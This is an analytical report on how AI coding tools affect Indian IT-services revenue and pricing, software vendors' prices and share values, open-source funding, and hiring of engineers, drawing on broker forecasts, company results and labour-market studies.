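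Nomura expects the drag to start easing within two or three quarters, because a large part of the business has already been through one round of price cuts and because TCS, Infosys and Cognizant have indicated that the pace is no longer increasing. Systematix, an Indian broker, also found AI-related pricing pressure broadly stable in the September quarter, but thinks it could intensify as models improve.

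Systematix has the better argument on this point. A client that renewed in 2024 negotiated a discount based on coding assistants, which save much less labour than the agents available now, so it has good reason to ask for a second discount at the next renewal, or sooner. Reuters reports that contracts are also getting shorter because clients don't want to commit while the technology is changing. The drag on revenue will ease only if AI stops reducing the work involved, or if clients use their savings to order more work.

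### Whether extra work can make up for lower prices

The largest firms' revenue has grown only slightly so far. Reuters reports that revenue at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1 to 3 percent in April to June 2026. The median large firm's revenue grew by about 0.35 percent from the previous quarter in constant currency, according to *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026).

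If AI lowered prices by 3.5 percent and revenue still rose by 2 percent, these firms must have delivered nearly 6 percent more work. If the lower prices caused all of that increase, it would be consistent with elastic demand. But services firms were already winning new business before AI, so much of the growth may have other causes, as with Bessen's figures for American software.

Smaller firms have grown much faster. In the same quarter, revenue rose by 16 percent at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, another mid-sized firm. Both had grown by double digits for at least eight quarters in a row. A huge workforce used to help a firm win contracts, but it matters less when each project needs fewer people. Phil Fersht, chief executive of HFS Research, told Reuters that smaller firms also win pilot projects by sending senior people quickly and pricing flexibly.

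This growth shows that AI deflation need not shrink every services firm. It is much weaker evidence that total demand is growing, because Kotak attributes the mid-sized firms' success to new contracts and a larger share of the market. If Persistent takes a contract from a larger rival and does the work for 30 percent less, Persistent grows but the industry's total revenue falls. Differences in size also distort the comparison, since a firm a tenth as large as TCS has to grow by 10 percent to add as much revenue as TCS adds by growing 1 percent. Some firms have also been buying others, which raises reported growth without any new demand.

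CLSA, another broker, expects the extra work created by AI to outweigh revenue deflation by fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2030. It forecasts revenue growth in the mid-to-high single digits by fiscal 2031, according to Webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026). CLSA calls AI "near term negative but long term positive" for these firms and sees no sign that large companies are making major cuts to IT-services budgets because of it. Most of the firms CLSA follows have growing order books.

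A software-services firm can sign many new contracts and still grow slowly. Infosys signed large contracts worth $5.2 billion in the September quarter, 62 percent of it new business (Infosys 2026). If the contracts run for five years, the new business from that quarter alone adds about $645 million a year, or 3 percent of Infosys's annual revenue. Yet the company expects revenue to grow by only 1 to 2 percent for the whole fiscal year, so most of the new work must be replacing contracts that ended or shrank.

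Kotak expects deflation to outweigh new AI work in the near to medium term, and CLSA agrees about the present. Brokers disagree mostly about how long this phase will last, and their estimates are guesses about future models and clients. Systematix gives the most concrete reason for optimism. As tokens get cheaper, more uses of AI become worth paying for, and someone has to build and connect them. This Jevons effect helps services firms only if clients hire them for the work.

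### Whether AI revenue is new or relabelled

The firms report rapid growth in AI revenue. In the September quarter, TCS's AI revenue reached an annual rate of $3.1 billion, more than 10 percent of its total. HCLTech reported $219 million from what it calls advanced AI, up 78 percent in a year. Infosys earned 10.5 percent of its revenue from AI, and its AI revenue grew 29 percent in three months.

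Infosys's figures show roughly how much AI work adds to total revenue. Its AI revenue rose by about $121 million in the September quarter, from about $419 million to about $540 million. Total revenue grew by about $61 million, or 1.2 percent in constant currency, so revenue from everything else fell by about $60 million, or 1.3 percent in one quarter. At that rate, the older business would lose about 5 percent of its revenue in a year.

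Clients may be cutting traditional work while buying new AI projects, or Infosys may be putting an AI label on work it would have done anyway. If an engineer uses an AI agent to move a bank's old system to the cloud, an accountant could record the invoice as either AI or traditional work.

Definitions of AI services vary so much that companies may well be relabelling existing work as AI. Nasscom, the industry's trade body, puts India's revenue from AI services at $10 billion to $12 billion, according to *AI to Boost India's IT Sector, Says Nasscom* (2026). That is 3 to 4 percent of the industry's $315 billion in revenue, compared with about 10 percent at TCS and Infosys. Those two companies may do a larger share of AI work than the rest of the industry, or they may define it more broadly.

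The consultant Neely (2026), in *AI revenue grows while the company stands still*, suggests ignoring the "AI revenue" label and checking whether total revenue is growing faster. At Infosys, growth is slowing. Revenue in January to March was 4.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026). Growth fell to 2.4 percent in April to June and 1.5 percent in July to September, while AI's share of revenue rose from 8.2 to 10.5 percent between those two quarters. In April the company forecast growth of 1.5 to 3.5 percent for the fiscal year. It lowered the top of that range to 3 percent in July and cut the forecast to between 1 and 2 percent in October.

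Relabelling also matters for Nomura's forecast of a recovery. Nomura expects AI's share of the industry's business to rise from about 10 percent to 15 or 20 percent by March 2028. If all of that increase were new business, it would add roughly 4 to 7 percent to revenue a year, enough to cover a drag of 3 to 4 percent. If half of it were relabelled existing work, it would add 2 to 4 percent a year, and revenue might not grow without other new business.

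Whether a firm labels a project "cloud" or "AI" makes no difference to its engineers. Someone who moves from one to the other still has a job. Their pay depends on the firm's total revenue, how much of it the firm spends on tokens and subcontractors, and how many people the firm needs to earn that revenue.

### Weak budgets and work taken in-house

AI is only one reason for slow growth. Crisil, a credit-rating agency, describes a four-year slowdown in Indian IT services that AI has deepened, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). The slowdown began before coding agents were in wide use. Crisil also blames weak optional spending by clients and uncertainty in the United States and Europe. Other analysts mention high energy prices and the conflict in the Middle East.

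Infosys's finance chief, Jayesh Sanghrajka, attributed the October forecast to pricing pressure from competition and from clients' demands for higher productivity, and also to softer volumes and weak optional spending in retail and technology. Volume is a misleading measure here because in IT services it usually means the hours or months of work billed. It therefore falls when AI makes the work quicker, even if the client receives just as much software.

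The results by sector do not separate the causes either. In a year, Infosys's revenue fell by 17.3 percent from technology companies and by 7.7 percent from retailers, while its revenue from life sciences companies grew by 32.5 percent. Differences this large suggest that individual contracts and clients' own fortunes matter a great deal, since AI speeds up programming for a drug company about as much as for a retailer. But technology companies are the clients best able to do the work themselves with AI agents, so the largest fall could be partly due to AI.

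Executives told Reuters that their firms are losing some work entirely because customers use AI to do it in-house. Many multinationals also run their own offices in India, known as global capability centres, which employ engineers directly. CLSA counts these centres as a lasting source of pressure on services firms.

The effect on engineers depends on how a client brings work in-house. If a bank moves a 100-person project from Infosys to its own centre in Bengaluru, India may still have 100 engineering jobs. If the bank gives the project to 20 of its own staff using AI agents, most of those jobs disappear. Infosys loses the same revenue either way, so its lost revenue overstates the loss to engineers in the first case. Services firms may also regain some work, because Nomura expects large companies to sell them some of these centres over the next year or two.

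### Staff and pay at the largest firms

Recent figures for the two largest Indian firms cover the September quarter of 2026. TCS's revenue figure comes from EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026), and the company's staff numbers from Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026).

| July to September 2026 | TCS | Infosys |
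|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $7,642 million | $5,145 million |
| Change from a year earlier | +2.4% in dollars | +1.5% in constant currency |
| Employees at the end of September | 598,056 | 332,542 |
| Change in three months | +4,258 | +4,480 |
| Revenue per employee, annual rate | $51,100 | $61,900 |
| Graduates hired since April | about 24,000 | about 8,000 |

Growth was slow at other firms too. HCLTech's constant-currency revenue rose 2.3 percent from the previous quarter, and Wipro's IT-services revenue was flat, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). Accenture, the industry's global leader, expected slow growth to continue.

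Revenue per employee at TCS has barely changed. It was about 1.5 percent higher than a year earlier, based on the September 2025 headcount of 593,314 given by Multibagg AI, a stock-research site. This understates the rise, because TCS cut about 20,000 jobs during the 2025 quarter and many of those people worked for part of it. Using the average headcount in each quarter, the rise is about 3.6 percent.

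On an hourly contract, revenue per employee equals the hourly rate multiplied by the hours billed, however much software the employee produces in those hours. It rises only if the firm keeps some of the productivity gain by raising its rate or charging for results. Nearly flat revenue per employee is what one would expect if productivity had risen and clients had taken most of the benefit, so TCS's small rise does not mean that AI has made its engineers only slightly more productive.

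Headcount has recovered since the cuts of 2025. The five largest Indian firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). TCS accounted for 13,537 of them, and its layoffs had held down the 2025 figure. Many graduates start work in the September quarter, so hiring in that quarter always looks stronger than demand.

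TCS's figures show a shift toward new graduates. About 24,000 graduates joined in those six months, but total headcount rose by only 13,537, so among everyone else about 10,500 more people left than joined. Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing company TeamLease Digital, said that layoffs exceed replacement hiring across the industry, particularly among people with 5 to 12 years' experience in maintenance, manual testing and technical support. Hiring for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering jobs is growing by about 16 percent a year, while total hiring has fallen by 3 percent.

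Replacing experienced staff with graduates saves money without lowering anyone's salary. If a graduate earns a quarter of what an experienced engineer earns, replacing 10,500 people in a workforce of 598,000 cuts average pay by a little over 1 percent. This composition effect, a change in average pay caused by a change in who is employed, would make the company's average pay a poor guide to how its remaining engineers are doing.

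The firms have also saved on pay more directly. Kotak lists layoffs, delayed or smaller pay rises and lower variable pay among the measures that have protected profits. Salaries have still gone up. TCS announced a pay rise for more than 80 percent of its staff in 2025, according to Multibagg AI, and pay rises reduced large firms' margins in the spring of 2026. As far as the evidence goes, AI deflation has slowed pay growth at these firms without reducing basic salaries.

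The pressure could last, because fewer people are leaving. At Infosys, 12.7 percent of employees left in the year to September 2026, down from 14.3 percent the year before. At TCS, the rate fell from 13.6 to 13.3 percent in one quarter. People usually stay when other employers offer less, so a firm can delay a pay rise without losing many of them. Khanna and Morales's low supply elasticity for India also suggests that a fall in demand would reduce pay more there than in the United States.

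## What changes at software product companies and in-house teams

A product company's price, unlike a services firm's invoice, depends little on the hours spent writing the software, because serving one more customer costs almost nothing.

Suppose a company sells a scheduling program that would have 12,000 customers at $1,500 a year, 10,000 at $2,000 and 7,500 at $2,500. Revenue is highest, at $20 million, when the price is $2,000. That is the best price whether development costs $10 million a year or AI cuts the cost to $5 million, so the price stays the same and the owners keep the saving.

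Software prices fall only when customers have a better alternative. The venture investor chudson argues in *What is Software Worth when Everyone Writes Software?* that software companies used to earn high margins partly because rivals needed so many hours of programming to catch up, and that this protection has gone. Cheaper coding therefore lowers prices mainly by letting in competitors and by letting customers build their own substitutes.

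*Microsoft and Software Survival*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, argues that competitors are the bigger danger, because every software company's rivals can now also write more code for less money. The essay compares this with newspapers, which all gained a worldwide audience from the internet at the same time and then lost their advertising. It predicts that customers will limit software spending to pay for tokens, and that vendors will grow by entering neighbouring markets.

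Vendors are already doing this. ServiceNow, whose main product runs companies' IT help desks, told investors in October that customers were replacing older customer-management systems with its own, according to JRJ's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. Customer management is Salesforce's main market. Salesforce has in turn spent or committed about $12 billion this year on two customer-service companies and a marketing company, based on the prices in Wheatley's *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026).

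### Building a tool or paying for one

To take an invented example, suppose a firm pays $50 a month per employee for a program that 150 employees use, or $90,000 a year. It could instead build its own version and pay for the upkeep, which includes engineers' time, hosting and tokens.

| Option | Cost to build | Upkeep per year | Total over five years | Users needed before building is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
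| Subscription | none | $90,000 | $450,000 | |
| Own tool, before AI | $400,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 | 300 |
| Own tool, AI writes it | $80,000 | $80,000 | $480,000 | 160 |
| Own tool, AI also does most of the upkeep | $80,000 | $30,000 | $230,000 | 77 |

Even if the cost of writing the program falls by 80 percent, building it is still not worthwhile for this firm, because most of the five-year cost is upkeep. The decision therefore depends on whether agents can do the upkeep too. Large customers have the strongest reason to build, because their subscription fee rises with every employee while the cost of having their own tool hardly changes.

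People who build their own software tend to discover late how much upkeep it needs. According to chudson, those who built their own customer-management system were euphoric at first. Then things broke, colleagues asked for new features, and the person who had written the first version had to become its developer and product manager. A subscription also pays for security patches, compliance and connections to other software, according to Stratechery.

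Still, vendors may have to charge less because customers could build the software themselves, even if none of them do. In the last row of the table, the vendor has to cut its price from $50 to about $25 a month to keep the customer. chudson expects this pressure on simple, narrow products, whose buyers will resist high prices because they believe they could build the products themselves.

Engineers do worse when a customer only threatens to build its own tool than when it builds one. Suppose the vendor has 1,000 customers like this firm and spends a fifth of its $90 million revenue on engineering. If 250 of them leave and the engineering budget shrinks in proportion, engineers at the vendor lose $4.5 million a year. If each of the 250 then spends $20,000 a year on engineers' time maintaining its own tool, engineers gain $5 million a year, in addition to the work of building the tools, because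 each customer is repeating work that the vendor did once. But if the vendor halves its price and keeps every customer, it loses $45 million of revenue and no customer pays engineers to build or maintain a tool.

### Share prices and revenue in 2026

Between late January and April 2026, the S&P 500 software and services index fell by more than 26 percent. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes the fall to the fear that companies would build their own applications. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the industry's name for subscription software. On 28 January ServiceNow gave a better sales forecast than analysts expected, but it did not reassure investors, according to Bloomberg's *ServiceNow Strong Results Overshadowed by AI Disruption Fear* (2026).

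The index then recovered, and by 6 October it was 5 percent up for the year. Analysts had raised their forecast of the sector's profit growth in 2026 from 13.8 percent in March to 20.6 percent. By late November software shares were slightly down for the year again, according to Herbert's (2026) Arabic-language Financial Times article, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Within the sector, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72 and 89 percent, while Salesforce and Adobe had lost more than 30 percent and Intuit 58 percent.

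Revenue has been much steadier than share prices at the two large vendors in this table.

| Latest quarter | Salesforce (to October 2026) | ServiceNow (to September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.63 billion | $4.11 billion |
| Growth over a year | 13% | 20.5% |
| Growth in the same quarter of 2025 | 9% | 22% |
| Company's forecast for the next quarter | Revenue growth of 8–10% | Growth in contracted revenue slows from 20.5% to 18.5% |
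| Share price afterwards | down more than 10% | down more than 24% |

Part of Salesforce's growth came from buying Informatica, a data company that supplied $470 million of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue grew by about 8 percent from the $10.3 billion that Salesforce (2025) reported a year earlier, slightly slower than the year before. Exchange rates caused part of ServiceNow's slowdown. In constant currency, its revenue grew by 20 percent, compared with the 20.5 percent that ServiceNow (2025) reported for the same quarter last year. It has since bought the security company Armis, so growth in the rest of its business probably slowed a little more.

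Few customers are leaving. ServiceNow's renewal rate was 98 percent, the same as a year earlier, when the company's figure excluded a large federal agency that had closed. Customers can renew at a lower price, so the rate is better evidence about whether they are replacing the software than about what they pay for it. Both companies also say that customers are signing longer contracts, whereas clients of Indian services firms want shorter ones. A firm planning to build its own system next year would have little reason to sign a longer contract, though some customers may have done so in return for a discount.

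Shares can fall this far without any fall in revenue. A standard formula values a company by dividing its yearly profit by the return investors require minus the growth they expect for ever. If they require 9 percent and expect 5 percent growth, a company that makes $100 million a year is worth $2.5 billion. If they expect 3 percent growth, it is worth $1.67 billion, a third less. TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌* reports that ServiceNow's shares lost a quarter of their value the day after it forecast slower growth in contracted revenue on 28 October. Investors evidently took the two-point slowdown as a sign that growth would slow further. They may be right, but a company growing at 18 percent still has plenty of money for engineers.

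### Which products are exposed

*The Deflation of Software* (Lucas, 2024) was an early argument that AI would shrink the software industry. Lucas was a banker at Goldman Sachs, but the essay is a personal view, not one of the bank's research forecasts. Lucas suggested that businesses could increasingly replace packaged software with tools built by generative AI, which would weaken vendors' pricing power and move their profits to customers. Lucas also expected software companies to merge and demand for offshore programming to fall.

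Lucas identified four things that protect an established product. The customer's data are hard to move out of it, the customer's employees are used to it, its vendor knows the customer's managers, and somebody has already worked out how to build the customer's way of working into software. AI had clearly weakened only the last of these. Simple applications that put a convenient screen in front of a database looked most at risk.

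Two years later, the forecast is partly right. Indian services firms are struggling to grow, and vendors are buying one another. Customers have not replaced enough packaged software to show up in the large vendors' revenue or renewals. But the essay set no date, so this is stronger evidence against a fast change than a slow one. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Jose that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be available to run coding agents.

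Lucas also thought that products with valuable data might survive as a store of that data behind an AI interface. In December Salesforce released a plug-in that lets employees plan client meetings and update sales records by talking to ChatGPT, and ServiceNow has announced one too. The records, permissions and controls stay with the vendor. But employees who work through ChatGPT no longer need to know Salesforce's screens, so users' familiarity with the product, one of the other three protections, is weakening too.

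Software vendors that charge per user can lose revenue when their customers employ fewer people, even if no rival takes the business. If a support department shrinks from 1,000 people to 700 because AI agents handle the simple cases, the vendor loses 30 percent of that revenue if its price per person stays the same. Stratechery sees this as Microsoft's main weakness, since its office software is organised around individual employees. ServiceNow sells AI agents that could reduce its own user numbers, and it is moving towards charging for usage. It says its AI help-desk worker resolves incidents 85 percent faster than people do. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, calls the per-employee business "durable".

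Share prices only partly fit what investors told Herbert, which is that private data and large customer bases protect software companies. Shares in Intuit, whose tax and accounting software is full of records and compliance rules, fell further than those of Salesforce or Adobe. The security companies did best, mainly because AI has made attacks a bigger worry and raised demand for their products. Growth in demand seems to matter at least as much as how hard a product is to copy.

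### How a product company sets its engineering budget

A company keeps hiring engineers as long as the next one brings in more than they cost. Suppose it stops at 50 engineers, who cost $200,000 each, because the next would only break even. Agents then raise each engineer's output by 20 percent, so the team does the work of 60. The company has already used its best ideas, so the amount of work one engineer used to do in a year would now bring in only $180,000. But a new engineer now does 1.2 times as much and brings in $216,000, so the company hires.

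If competition lowers the product's price by 5 percent, and the value of new features falls with it, the next engineer still brings in about $205,000 and is worth hiring. If the price falls by 10 percent, the figure drops to about $194,000 and the company wants fewer engineers. If tokens cost $10,000 per engineer a year, even the 5 percent price cut is enough to stop the hiring. Higher productivity can therefore raise the budget while prices fall, but only if valuable work remains.

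Competition can also raise engineering budgets when the industry's revenue isn't growing. Suppose two vendors each earn $50 million, and either could take $5 million from the other by spending $2 million on new features. If both spend the money, neither gains customers, and engineers receive $4 million more while the owners receive $4 million less. If Stratechery is right that vendors will fight over existing customers, this extra spending on engineers could hurt software shares.

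The companies' own decisions point in several directions:

- GitLab, which sells tools to programmers, announced job cuts in May. It planned to remove up to three layers of management in some functions and split research and development into about 60 smaller teams, nearly twice as many as before. It also said that cheaper software would increase demand. Willison (2026) shares that hope but points out that GitLab has a strong incentive to believe it, as its shares had halved in a year.
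- Salesforce's operating costs rose by about 11 percent over the year, going by its revenue and margins. The total includes Informatica and everything else the company pays for, so engineering may have grown faster or slower.
- Microsoft gave some of its scarce AI chips to its own research and development teams. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that growth in Azure, its cloud business, would have been above 40 percent if Azure had received all the chips that arrived in the previous two quarters.

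Microsoft's decision shows that computing has become an expensive part of the engineering budget, because chips used by engineers can't also earn money from customers. It doesn't show that the money came out of salaries. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study used at least part of the gain from agents to do more work, finishing 13.7 percent more tasks after adopting them.

### In-house teams

In-house teams have no software revenue to lose. Suppose a supermarket is considering a program that predicts how much fruit each shop will sell. Two engineers would take a year to write it, at a cost of $400,000, and it would prevent $350,000 of spoilage before it needed replacing, so the supermarket doesn't build it. If the engineers become 20 percent more productive, the program costs about $333,000 and still saves $350,000, so it is worth building.

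At a product company, competition from cheaper software can reduce the value of each new feature. In-house teams are better protected from this, but their manager may still prefer to use the gain to cut the payroll. The manager can be certain of the saving on salaries and will see it in this year's accounts, whereas the saving on fruit is only a forecast.

Rival supermarkets can write the same program, and competition may then lead them to pass the savings on to shoppers. Each chain would profit less from the program but would still need it, because a chain without it would have higher costs than the others.

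Another company's engineers may also do the work. ServiceNow says it built a tool for a large logistics company that analyses shipment problems, saves nearly 100,000 hours a year and cuts the time to resolve a problem from three days to under 30 minutes. The hours saved equal about 50 full-time jobs, and all of the gain is in the freight business. ServiceNow also sent its own engineers to build a risk-reporting system for a consumer finance company. These are a vendor's accounts of its own successes, but they show that a firm can get custom software without adding to its own team.

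In-house teams may gain some work. If a firm pays for its AI tokens by cancelling a software subscription, as Stratechery expects some to do, the vendor loses revenue, while the firm's own engineers get better tools and perhaps a new program to maintain. If the firm pays for the tokens by leaving jobs unfilled, the same spending replaces engineers. The effect of a rising AI budget on engineers therefore depends on what the firm cut to pay for it.

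### Who pays for open-source software

Product companies and in-house teams both rely on open-source software, which is code that anyone may use without paying. Its maintainers often earn money indirectly, when some of the people who read the documentation go on to buy a paid extra, hire them as consultants or offer them a job. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI cuts off this income, because an agent can choose and install a package without its user visiting the project's website.

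Their example is Tailwind, a toolkit for designing web pages. Downloads have kept rising, but its creator reported in January that visits to the documentation were down about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue was down close to 80 percent.

The paper models this with users who choose between packages, and developers who decide whether to start a project and then whether it is good enough to release. AI makes existing packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of writing new ones. It also reduces the maintainer's reward in proportion to the share of people who use the package through AI. With that share at 70 percent, the paper's formulas and preferred values give these changes:

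| Outcome | Only developers use AI | Users also rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's reward per user | no change | −70% |
| Projects started | +16% | −74% |
| Packages released | no change | −70% |
| Average quality | +5% | −5% |
| Value to users | +5% | −36% |

The loss is so large because AI lowers the cost of developing a package by only about 12 percent. That can make up for an 11 percent fall in the reward, but not a 70 percent fall.

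The result depends on maintainers earning their living from the attention their packages attract, and many do not. A survey cited in the paper estimates that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as their own employees' time. Engineers whose employers pay for the work do not need income from visitors to a website. The model also keeps the cost of releasing and maintaining a package fixed. The number of packages depends on the reward divided by that cost, so if agents halved the cost, the number released would fall by 40 percent instead of 70. AI can also add to maintainers' work. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that a fifth of the security reports sent to the project in 2025 were AI-generated junk.

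Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians. If maintainers had no other income, each person using a package through AI would have to bring in at least 84 percent as much money as a direct user for as many new projects to start as before. If nobody pays and a package is neglected, the companies that depend on it will have to assign their own engineers to maintain it. That would make software more expensive to produce and turn some unpaid maintenance into salaried work.

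## What AI coding tools have done to hiring and employment

Large companies that adopted an AI coding assistant went on to hire fewer engineers, but there is no sign that they laid more people off. Raymond and Dillon found this by following 5,414 multinational companies from January 2021 to June 2025. Together the companies have 45 million employees, including 38 percent of American programmers.

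The effect is hard to measure because companies that buy new tools early were often already growing. If such a company hires 50 engineers after adopting AI, it might have hired them anyway. Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who gets the tool first.

### How the Copilot experiment worked

All the companies were already customers of GitHub when it launched the enterprise version of its assistant, Copilot, in January 2023. Their contracts came up for review on dates set before Copilot existed.

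In a large company, legal, security and purchasing staff have to approve a new tool before engineers can use it, and coordinating them takes effort. They are already working together during a contract review, so that is the easiest time to add Copilot. A company with a review in February 2023 was therefore likely to adopt it earlier than a similar company with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to how many engineers either wanted to hire.

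The estimate takes three steps:

1. Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had reached their review with companies that were still waiting for theirs. A year after the review, the first group was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot.
2. They made the same comparison for hiring. A year after the review, companies were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers, meaning people who build, test, secure or support software.
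3. They divided the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. For most companies the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot by then, so it should not have changed their hiring. The whole drop must come from the 19.3 percent that adopted because of the review, and hiring at those companies must have fallen about five times as much as the average.

Simple division gives a drop of 39 percent. Raymond and Dillon divide logarithms instead, which suits large percentage changes better, and get 34 percent for monthly hiring. Their quarterly data, which they use for the more detailed results, show a 29 percent drop, so a company that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would now hire 39.

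The 7.6 percent figure is narrowly statistically significant. The 29 percent figure is far less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. So the reviews probably reduced hiring, but the estimate of how much Copilot affects a company that adopts it is rough.

The method also assumes that a contract review affects hiring only through Copilot. That would be wrong if, for example, companies set their budgets at the same time of year as their reviews. But reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch did not reduce the hiring of accountants. The drop in technical hiring also began about five months after the review, whereas a budget cut would probably have reduced hiring sooner.

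Companies had 14 percent fewer technical vacancies open a year after the review, and each vacancy stayed open about as long as before. They were evidently looking for fewer people, since a shortage of suitable candidates would have kept vacancies open longer.

### Why headcount has hardly moved

Raymond and Dillon found no clear change in the number of technical workers leaving, and their data rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent. Total technical headcount was 1.6 percent lower a year after the review, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

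This is consistent with the fall in hiring, because an employer can hire less for a long time before its headcount changes much. The average company in the study had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. If it hires 7.6 percent fewer, after a year it has 16 fewer workers than it otherwise would, or 2 percent of its technical staff. Even a drop from 55 hires a quarter to 39 would leave it with about 64 fewer after a year, or 8 percent.

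Chen and Stratton found no effect of coding agents on employment in data up to March 2026. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff or more than 13.8 percent in its number of engineers.

These limits rule out companies dismissing much of their engineering staff once they have agents, but not a serious slowdown in hiring. An 8 percent shortfall in engineers would be well within them. The tighter limit on total staff doesn't rule out much more, because engineers may be a small part of the total. Technical workers made up about an eighth of staff at the companies in the Copilot study, so a company like that could lose a fifth of them and its total employment would fall by only 2.5 percent.

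### The loss of junior coding jobs

Raymond and Dillon used a language model to help determine which jobs employers had stopped filling. From descriptions of technical jobs that began before Copilot's launch, the model estimated how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. Software engineers had the highest share, at 47 percent, compared with 15 percent for cybersecurity engineers and 7 percent for systems engineers.

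Hiring fell in jobs that were both junior and code-heavy, but it did not fall more in junior jobs overall, or in code-heavy jobs overall, than in other jobs. At companies that adopted Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, with no detectable change in hiring of experienced ones.

| Estimated effect on technical hiring | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
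|---|---|---|
| Share of junior hires who enter code-heavy roles | 72% | 52% |
| Junior share of hires in code-heavy roles | 57% | 45% |
| Junior share of hires in other technical roles | 54% | 68% |

The last row suggests that some beginners who would have started as software engineers now find their first jobs in infrastructure or security instead.

This is probably because a junior engineer's work consists largely of small, well-defined coding tasks. Experienced engineers who used to hand these to a junior colleague can now do them with Copilot. Their own job also includes designing systems, working with other teams and taking responsibility for the result, which an assistant does not do. More code also creates more work for the people who know how to check it, as the review bottleneck shows.

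Employers also became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired. New recruits to those jobs were about 1.3 years further past their first degree and 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Hiring from outside the company fell by about 13 percent, while internal moves stayed roughly steady.

This fits poorly with Harvey's version of the wage argument, in which AI lets more people do the job and so allows employers to pay less. In experiments, assistants help novices most, but these companies responded by hiring fewer of them. There is also no sign that the companies used Copilot to shift work to lower-paid engineers in India. The estimated fall in hiring was larger there than in the companies' home countries, although the estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

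The study has limits that matter for the wage argument. Copilot was mainly an assistant during the period studied, and agents may also affect more senior people. The data don't include wages. They also cover only large, established companies, and graduates those companies turned down may have found work at smaller firms. But companies that adopted Copilot may also have won business from rivals, who then hired less. The effect on the whole labour market could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect within these companies.

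### The slowdown in American coding jobs

National figures cover the whole market but make it harder to isolate AI's effect. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used a monthly household survey to track about 5.7 million American "coders". They define coders as people in occupations where programming is an important skill, including software developers, database administrators and some scientists.

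The number of coders grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and has grown by about 1 percent a year since. Employment is also still rising in Bessen's developer count.

To check whether coders had simply been working in industries that stopped growing, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them as it grew or shrank. For example, if the number of other staff at a bank grows by 2 percent in a year, the number of coders should also grow by 2 percent. If it stays flat instead, something has reduced the bank's demand for coders relative to other workers.

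After this adjustment, a slowdown of about 3 percentage points a year remains. Over three years that adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs, since reducing 5.7 million by 3 percent three times leaves about 5.2 million.

Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI has destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of these people will have found work in other occupations, and AI was not the only thing that changed in 2022. Interest rates began to rise in March, and companies were recovering from a pandemic hiring spree. A tax change also required them to deduct software development costs over several years. The industry comparison removes the effect of anything that slowed a whole industry evenly, but the tax change could have affected coders more than their colleagues.

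The timing is ambiguous too. The gap widened mostly from the middle of 2024, which would make sense if employers waited to see how good the tools were. But a statistical test dates the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The result also depends on who counts as a coder, and loses statistical significance in about half the checks that make the group a quarter larger or smaller.

The slowdown also reached companies outside the technology sector. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, such as software and IT services, coder employment stopped growing after rising by about 6 percent a year. In other industries, growth slowed from nearly 4 percent to about 2 percent. Most of the difference between the two groups reflects how fast the industries themselves grew. After adjustment for industry growth, the slowdown is 3.6 percentage points in the first group and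 3.0 in the second, which is little evidence that in-house teams are better protected.

### Young workers on company payrolls

Payroll records let researchers compare workers by age. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other companies. Its main sample contains between 3.5 million and 5 million American employees each month, up to June 2026.

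Researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared the most exposed two fifths with the rest. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have 110 young workers for every 89 they have now. That is a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

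As in the Copilot study, the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs since 2022, in exposed occupations and others alike.

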